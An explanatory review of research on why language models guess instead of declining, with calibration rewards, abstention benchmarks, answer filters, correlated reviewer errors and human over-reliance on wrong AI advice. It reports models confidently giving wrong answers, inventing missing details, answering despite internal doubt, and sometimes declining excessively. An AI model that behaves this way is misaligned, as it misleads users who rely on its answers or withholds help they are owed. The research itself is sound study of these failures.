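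As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, a prompt might include the rule that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or equivalently that declining earns 75% of the credit. By the $c/(1+c)$ rule, the model should then answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Existing benchmarks could keep their questions and add a sentence stating the penalty.

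To test whether this would change what developers adopt, the researchers applied a simple safeguard to four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The wrong-answer shares below are calculated from the published scores.

| SimpleQA, without the safeguard → with it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
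| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a stated penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. It helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but only because the researchers changed the procedure to let the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

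Telling the models the penalty did not eliminate their overconfidence. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but when it was 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that is cautious only when told the penalty could still guess in ordinary use.

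### What reasoning training did to declining

If the incentive argument is right, models should decline to answer less often after reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others lack a necessary detail. In one, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention its weight. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting the background information. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem counted as declining. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

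After reasoning training, models declined to answer 24% less often on average. They also declined less often in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. One model, s1.1, often made up the information missing from a question and solved the resulting problem. The models expressed more doubt in their chains of thought than in their final answers, so they had often raised doubts and then answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline.

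The 24% figure comes from two pairs of models, s1.1 against Qwen 2.5 32B and a 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation against Llama 3.3 70B. It is often quoted as a general drawback of reasoning training, but two pairs are too few to support that. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, not through RLVR. The comparison shows that this kind of training made them decline to answer less often, but it doesn't test the effect of the 1-or-0 reward.

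A second experiment compared the stages of training using Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined mostly rose as it learned from example answers and then from comparisons of better and worse responses, but fell again in the RLVR stage. For questions with missing details, though, the share fell sharply earlier, when the model learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few questions of this type. The question that left out the dog's weight would therefore have been a problem even without RLVR.

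Reasoning training can make a model worse at declining to answer, but it doesn't always, and much depends on the rest of the training. Giving s1.1 more thinking tokens raised its accuracy, but how often it declined stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. In Zhao and colleagues' closed-book tests, switching thinking on made GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B decline far more often. A system prompt that described when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

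### A reward for honest confidence

A direct remedy is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $p$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

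$$R = z - (p - z)^2$$

For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 30% gives a reward of $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$ when the guess is right and $-0.09$ when it is wrong, so the average reward is 0.09. A stated confidence of 100% gives 1 when the guess is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average is −0.4. Under RLVR, the average is 0.3 in both cases.

One might fear that a model would learn to give answers it knows to be wrong, since those are easy to be calibrated about. The Brier penalty rules this out. For an answer with a true chance $q$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q$, and the average reward is then

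$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

This grows with $q$, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating the true chance that it is right.

Other proper scoring rules don't all have this property. Suppose the reward used the log score, which adds $\ln p$ when the answer is right and $\ln(1-p)$ when it is wrong. At an honest 30%, the average is

$$0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$$

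Under a log penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. This is more than the model's best answer would earn on average, unless that answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right. The problem arises because the log penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that any proper scoring rule with a limited penalty avoids it if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

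RLCR still never favours declining to answer. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong and the model states a confidence of 0, it earns 0, whereas a guess honestly labelled with confidence $q$ earns $q^2$ on average, which is more for any $q$ above 0. The method trains a model to label its guesses accurately, but someone else has to decide which guesses to use.

### Results with a 7-billion-parameter model

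Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on more questions of this kind and on six datasets not used in training, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

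| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from RLVR's 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than a point of accuracy. RLVR's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, which is what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. Its AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, is also consistent with that.

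The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the RLVR model had no practice stating its confidence before the test. A fairer comparison is with the separate confidence model, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to predict whether the first copy's answers were right. Its ECE was close to RLCR's, but on unfamiliar questions RLCR was clearly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR also needs only one model.

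HotpotQA with missing paragraphs is also an easy test for this method, because the model can see when evidence is absent. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A version trained on mathematics lowered the calibration error on mathematics questions from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by DeepSeek-R1, improved calibration further but noticeably reduced accuracy on other subjects.

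### Later versions of the reward

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, added a rule for declining to answer. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, with prompts that each stated a penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty varied from question to question, and the reward applied it. The model declined about equally often whatever the penalty, and it declined too much even when there was no penalty. This suggests that stated penalties may not be enough, although the larger models in Kalai and colleagues' test did adjust.

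Their second approach takes the threshold out of the prompt. The model always gives an answer and a confidence $p$, and software withholds the answer if $p$ is below the user's threshold $t$. Let a right answer score 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one $2t-1$. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average score is

$$\int_0^p (2z-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2pz - p^2 = z - (p-z)^2$$

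That is RLCR's reward. A model that scores well on it is therefore ready for users with any tolerance for error. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds, which leads to a log score. They kept $p$ slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the score stayed finite.

Researchers measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers on a hard mathematics test improved when a model could withhold answers. The gain on a log scale was 0.806 for a small model trained for the task and 0.207 for GPT-5, which was not. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose 2.2-fold and 1.2-fold respectively, each relative to the model's own starting point. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error matched those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it could answer far fewer of the questions correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that can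 answer few questions can be well calibrated by stating low confidence throughout.

In October 2026, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) added a second figure, the model's confidence in its reasoning. The reward for a right answer shrinks if the two figures differ, and the reward for a wrong answer shrinks further as the model's stated confidence in its reasoning rises. Lee and Lee compared the method with RLVR and their own runs of RLCR on three models, all trained on mathematics.

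| Unfamiliar tasks, RLVR → RLCR → RL-ARC | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 → 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.50 → 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 → 0.22 → 0.17 | 0.55 → 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from R1 | 0.53 → 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.64 → 0.64 |

RL-ARC lowered the calibration error in every case, but two of the three models got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reward may explain both results, since nothing in it checks whether the reasoning is sound and its extra penalties push confidence down. With both penalties at full weight, a model earns the most by stating about 25% confidence in an answer that has a 30% chance of being right, and about 58% in one that has a 70% chance. The reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule. Understating confidence helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would hurt one that is already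 calibrated.

These runs also show that RLCR can lower accuracy. On mathematics, the Llama model reached 59.5% accuracy with RLVR, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC. The proof that honesty doesn't reduce accuracy applies to the best possible model under the reward, and a real training run can stop well short of that.

Some questions call for several possible answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses for a patient's symptoms, with a confidence for each. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR to give a single answer produced 0.65 and used more than twice as many tokens. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so this training may help a doctor who reads the whole list but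 would hurt one who reads only the first diagnosis.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

All of these rewards come from experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The leading companies describe their training in much more general terms. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists alignment improvements that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't specify what score the grader gives for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the guidelines gave no numbers. Penalties of 0.1 and 99 for a wrong answer both fit that ranking, yet they imply confidence thresholds of 9% and 99%, respectively.

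*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's most relevant experiment. The researchers mixed a small share of realistic conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and admitting the limits of one's knowledge. In one type of scenario, the model has to acknowledge uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. On 44 of 53 evaluations, including one of high-confidence medical errors, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute. Health results improved even when the added conversations contained no health or science.

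This suggests that a little training on admitting doubt can carry over to other subjects. But many of the 53 evaluations measure other things, such as deception and cheating on tasks, so the count is weak evidence about calibration.

Anthropic now uses a closed-book test on 41 subjects that marks each answer as right, wrong or declined and weighs right answers against wrong ones, according to its *Transparency Hub*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. Its net score was higher than Sonnet 5's but lower than those of the other Claude models compared. A test like this makes guessing visible, but it removes the incentive to guess only if the company also uses the results to train and select models.

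### Scoring right, wrong and declined answers separately

In a September 2026 paper, Ravikumar proposes that all the main benchmarks do something similar. Each benchmark would score right, wrong and declined answers separately, report how often each model declines, include questions known to be unanswerable, and publish calibration measures beside accuracy. To show the effect, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The results for four of those models appear here.

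| SimpleQA | Declined | Right | Wrong | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Declining everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second of the eight models on accuracy but sixth when each wrong answer loses 1 point. With a penalty of 2 points, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first although it answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly, and a program that declined every question would have scored higher than all eight. A buyer can learn little about a model's knowledge from such a ranking. Ravikumar's solution is to publish scores for a range of penalties, so that readers can look up the one that fits their own use. A model is worth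 consulting as long as its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. For o1-preview that accuracy was 47%, so it scores better than declining every question only if the penalty is less than about 0.9 points.

The strongest objection to the claim that benchmark reform is necessary is that companies have already used honesty training to make their models decline to answer more often, without new benchmarks. Ravikumar replies with a conjecture that such training works where a model can detect its own uncertainty and probably fails where it is confident but wrong. The paper also relies on a theorem that a system which always answers, and answers every rewording of a question consistently, must make infinitely many errors on some classes of problem, but Ravikumar concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to current models. The 24% figure from AbstentionBench,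 with its two pairs of older models, is therefore a main piece of evidence that reform is necessary.

The large fall in hallucination rates since late 2025 happened while most major benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer, which supports the objection. But the fall appeared on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers and on which companies now compete, so it could equally show that changing the scoring changes how models behave.

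Other objections are practical. One audit that Ravikumar cites found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that sensibly declines to answer a faulty question would score lower than one that gives the answer key's wrong answer. Models may also decline more often in languages with little training text, such as Swahili. That is appropriate if they know less in those languages, but unfair if they decline more on questions they could answer equally well, and an overall average would hide the difference. New scores would also not be comparable with old ones unless benchmark maintainers published both for a while.

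The proposal also covers only questions with a single short answer. A long medical or legal reply can contain dozens of claims, some right, some wrong and some properly hedged. Ravikumar does not settle how to score a model that declines to make one claim but makes the rest.

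## How can a system tell which answers to withhold?

Developers can train a model to guess less, but a hospital or law firm that rents a finished model has to work with the answers it gets. It can add a software filter that releases some answers to the user and sends the others to a person for checking. The filter needs a signal available before anyone knows whether the answer is right, such as the model's stated confidence, the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or a second model's assessment of the answer.

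### A filter on 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a filter flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. The filter sends 195 answers to review (60 wrong and 135 right) and releases 805, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate among released answers is 5%, half the rate without the filter. Sending 195 answers to review at random would have left about 80 errors.

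Let $e$ be the share of all answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong answers that the filter flags, and $f$ the share of right answers that it flags. The error rate among released answers is then

$$\frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The result depends heavily on $e$. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the same filter releases 4 of them, but reviewers read about 26 flagged answers for each error they find. If 500 are wrong, about a third of the released answers are still wrong.

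In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini about obscure facts. It got more than half of the questions wrong, which is close to the last case above. Withholding answers when the model's stated confidence fell below a cut-off held back 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. That is about as good as the filter in the example, yet 32% of the released answers were wrong. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain held back 88% of the wrong answers, but also 53% of the right ones. The same instruction made a small Llama model decline almost every question.

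As a yes-or-no signal, the filter in the example has an AUROC of 0.725, which gives a rough standard for the figures below.

### Stated confidence and standing by an answer

Stated confidence is the easiest of these signals to obtain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a June 2026 paper by Kumaran of Google DeepMind, tests what it measures. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that a second stage would follow. It then saw its answer again, along with its chain of thought if it was a reasoning model, and chose whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

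Kumaran measured how well models' confidence ratings predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model kept or withdrew it. For four models that did not think at length, confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 and gpt-oss-120b, it did so in 15 of 16 combinations, and the median gap was 0.16.

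The gap could arise even if stated confidence were nothing more than an imperfect estimate of being right, because if a model withdraws every answer below a certain confidence level, its confidence will predict that decision perfectly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. Token probabilities were the better guide to correctness in the models without long thinking. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Part of stated confidence therefore seems to reflect the model's tendency to commit to an answer and to carry no information about whether the answer is right. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models because their token probabilities are a poorer guide to correctness.

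Stated confidence is still somewhat useful. The reasoning models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But asking a model whether it stands by its answer probably adds little to the confidence figure it has already given, because both reflect the same readiness to commit to an answer.

### Own answers and other people's

Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers in two ways, as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. When asked for a percentage, the models gave an average of 18 points more confidence to the answers presented as their own, with differences ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3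 30B. When they chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points.

This suggests an easy correction: present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. Doing so lowered the expected calibration error by 18 points with percentages and 26 points with the verbal scale. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options of every multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong. Almost anything that lowers confidence would improve calibration on such a set. Relabelling helps a filter only if it lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, which calibration error doesn't measure. The same doubt applies to the second pass that Mei and colleagues tried.

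The experiment also used answers that the researchers supplied, without a chain of thought. A reasoning model given its own long argument again may detect that the argument is its own, or be influenced by it, however it is labeled.

### Token probability after a long chain of thought

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer, so they cost nothing extra where the provider releases them. In a reasoning model, however, the probability of the answer's tokens is nearly always very high. The reason is clear from how a model arrives at an answer $a$ to a question $x$ through some chain of thought $T$:

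$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, T)$$

Most of the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes. The probability of the answer's tokens is only the last factor, $P(a \mid x, T)$, calculated for the one chain it did write. Once gpt-oss-20b had written "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" about the AAAI fellowship, the digits of 2005 were almost certain to follow, whether or not the year was correct. *The Cost of Reasoning* measured this inflation of the answer's probability in models that read images.

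A filter can still work when probabilities are inflated. If right answers typically have a probability of 0.999 and wrong ones 0.99, a cut-off between the two separates them. But such tiny differences may be only weakly related to correctness. Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make with reasoning models, so neither signal was clearly better.

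Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, therefore measure confidence in the chain of thought and leave out the final answer. By their measure, confidence is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. They first averaged it over whole responses from gpt-oss-120b to a set of programming problems, and correct solutions had higher confidence than wrong ones. But on the problems that the model solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, wrong solutions averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79, and many of the wrong ones had exceptionally high confidence.

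Kong and colleagues explain this as a failure to explore. A model that is sure of its approach from the first lines of a hard problem has probably overlooked the alternatives. They propose a score that rewards confidence at the end of the chain and subtracts confidence at the beginning:

$$S = C_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,C_{\text{initial}}$$

Choosing the attempt with the highest score solved 69.7% of the programming problems, compared with 65.7% for a single attempt.

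The reversal on hard problems partly comes from how the researchers selected them. They counted a problem as hard if the model solved it less than 20% of the time, which removes many confident right answers from the group but keeps the confident wrong ones. A user can't sort questions this way in advance. But the result matters for a system that generates several solutions and releases the one the model is most confident in, because on a hard problem that solution will tend to be wrong.

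### Asking the same model several times

Checking whether repeated answers agree takes more computation, because each extra answer requires another full chain of thought. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured what the extra answers add. The researchers ran three open reasoning models on exam questions in 17 subjects. They also averaged agreement and stated confidence into a single signal.

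| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 2 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.699 | 0.634 | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.779 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

The combined signal with two answers beats agreement among eight in health and engineering, at a quarter of the cost. Agreement between two answers can only be full or half, so it leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. Going from two answers to eight adds little more. Law is the hard case. A single confidence figure there is only slightly better than a coin toss, and even eight answers with both signals don't reach the 0.725 of the filter in the example. (These are multiple-choice exams, and the models are fairly small.)

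Agreement between repeated answers fails as a test when a model consistently makes the same mistake, because agreement measures how stable an answer is rather than whether it is correct. If a model gives one particular wrong answer on 90% of its tries, at least 8 out of 10 tries will agree on that answer 93% of the time. Running 100 tries would only estimate the 90% more precisely.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate course who had each drawn 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was about as accurate but repeated the same answer less often, so its level of agreement was a more useful warning of error. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason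 step by step reduced the share of wrong answers among those with at least 80% agreement from 39% to 28%.

On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave confident wrong answers to every participant who tried them, even though each participant wrote their own prompt. Some of the agreement came from a preference for particular answer positions, which Ding detected by shuffling the options. These models are old and don't think at length, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to current ones. But the two-try safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested still missed about a third of the wrong answers from three leading models. It could also miss GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated failures on the same few Humanity's First Exam questions.

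Treating agreement as truth is even riskier during training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, rewarded a model for giving the answer most of its attempts agreed on, and for confidence that matched the level of agreement. They warn that this can reinforce itself until every attempt gives the same wrong answer with confidence near 100%. Their method slows this by taking its targets from earlier training rounds.

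### A second model as reviewer

A different model seems a better check, since it might not share the misconception. It costs at least one more run, and it catches an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims. If one model accepts a share $p_1$ of false claims, another accepts a share $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the share of false claims that both accept is

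$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model reviews another's claims, and each accepts one false claim in ten. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1% of false claims, so the reviewer would catch 90% of the first model's errors. In one test, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family. At that correlation, both would accept 4.2% of false claims, and the reviewer would catch only 58% of the first model's errors. For models from different families, the average correlation was 0.26, at which both would accept 3.3% and the reviewer would catch 67%.

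So a reviewer from another company helps, but less than one might hope. In that test, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. In another version, mixed pairs did slightly worse, with 8.9% against 8.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they are related. In the example, halving the reviewer's own error rate to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the share that both accept to 2.9%, a bigger gain than changing families. (The family figures come from small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. Errors in the models' written verdicts were about equally correlated.)

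Gorbett and colleagues also suggest detecting some shared errors, without knowing the right answers, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a consistent misconception, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

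When a more accurate reviewer is wrong, it may be more likely to make the same mistake as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the multiple-choice test MMLU. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Faulty MMLU questions could explain some of this, because when the answer key is wrong, good models that agree on the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake.

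The same pattern appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models had the right answer.

Adding more reviewers helps less and less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts $k$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

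$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes.

Developers can choose panels whose members differ more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by testing how well their replies to everyday prompts compress together. Majority votes by the most varied panels of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally accurate panels chosen at random. When at least four members had to agree, the varied panels declined more questions but were no more accurate on those they answered.

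Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an upper limit for such schemes. All 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method that picks one of their answers can be right on those. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, some of which may have a faulty answer key. A filter can still do better than a vote on these problems because it doesn't have to find the right answer. If the models give many different wrong answers, the filter can withhold all of them because they disagree.

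### Setting the cut-off on labelled answers

The raw value of any signal is a poor guide to where the cut-off should be. Developers usually collect several hundred questions like those the system will receive, have experts mark the model's answers, and record the signal's value for each answer. They can then count how many wrong answers the filter would release, and how many right ones it would withhold, at every possible cut-off. They choose among the cut-offs based on how serious a mistake would be and how much time is available for review.

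The number of labelled errors limits the precision of any estimate of the share of errors a filter catches. If 500 labelled answers include 50 wrong ones and the filter flags 30 of them, the estimate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. In the 1,000-answer example, the filter could then release between 26 and 54 wrong answers.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using trivia questions and Qwen3-14B with its thinking switched off. The signal was the probability the model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether its answer was correct. They tested cut-offs of 65% and 85% and averaged the results. With the raw signal, the filter released 71% of answers, and 36% of these were wrong. After they used 500 labelled answers to convert the signal into realistic probabilities, the filter released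 20% of answers, and 23% of these were wrong. At the 85% cut-off, this second filter released only two of 2,000 answers.

This kind of conversion can't improve the ranking of the answers. To improve it, Terven and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on 8,000 labelled answers to predict which were right. This raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85. The filter released 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

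They then applied the trained filter, without adjusting it, to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

| Required chance of being right | Wrong answers expected, at most | Wrong among released, trivia | Wrong among released, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 85% | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

The filter performed as promised on the questions it was adjusted for, but not on the others. Strict grading exaggerates the failure somewhat, because the program marked an answer wrong if its wording did not match the reference. When a person checked a sample, 40 of the 62 answers marked wrong were right. Even after those corrections, the filter scored slightly worse on NQ-Open than declining every question. Training for calibration can generalize just as poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that had been trained on mathematics with RLCR. Its confidence was well calibrated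 on other mathematics questions, but its expected calibration error on factual questions was 0.73.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the cut-off in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of all questions to end in a wrong answer being released. For each possible cut-off, it counts the labelled answers that are both wrong and above it. With $n$ labelled answers and $k$ such errors, it takes the lowest cut-off for which

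$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le 0.05$$

and for which every stricter cut-off also passes. With 500 labelled answers, $k$ can be at most 24. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next answer is another error. The chance that the next question leads to a released wrong answer is then at most 5%. This holds for any model and any signal, even a useless one, although a useless signal would force the hospital to withhold most of the right answers too.

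Terven and colleagues point out that the guarantee limits wrong released answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of released answers, which is probably what users have in mind. If the filter releases only 20% of answers, up to a quarter of those can be wrong without exceeding the 5% limit.

It also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new question and the labelled ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same stream of questions satisfies this. The assumption fails if the developer labels trivia and users ask about drug interactions, or if a new version of the model replaces the one that produced the labelled answers. Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average. The rate could be 2% for common drugs and 20% for rare ones, and a hospital that wants the limit to hold for rare drugs needs enough labelled answers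 about them.

The hospital has to keep labelling new answers, including a random sample of those the filter released, to notice when the guarantee no longer holds. If it checks only flagged answers, it will never find the errors that no signal flagged.

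## Do people notice when a confident answer is wrong?

A filter that sends doubtful answers to a person helps only if that person notices the errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how people respond to wrong advice when they can decline to answer. In one experiment, access to AI cut the share of "I don't know" replies from 44% to 3%. In three others, it cut accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% among participants with no money at stake.

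### Six questions about films

For the five experiments, the researchers recruited 3,132 people, most of them in the United States, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. About half could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. In four of the experiments, the AI's advice came from a fixed set of answers that the model had given earlier.

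The advice was deliberately wrong, so the study shows how wrong answers affect people, not how often AI misleads them. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, since the tool was bad, but the participants didn't know it was bad. Someone who has found AI assistants right on most questions has good reason to trust one about a football shirt. No one has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

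One experiment with 843 people also varied the stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Share of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

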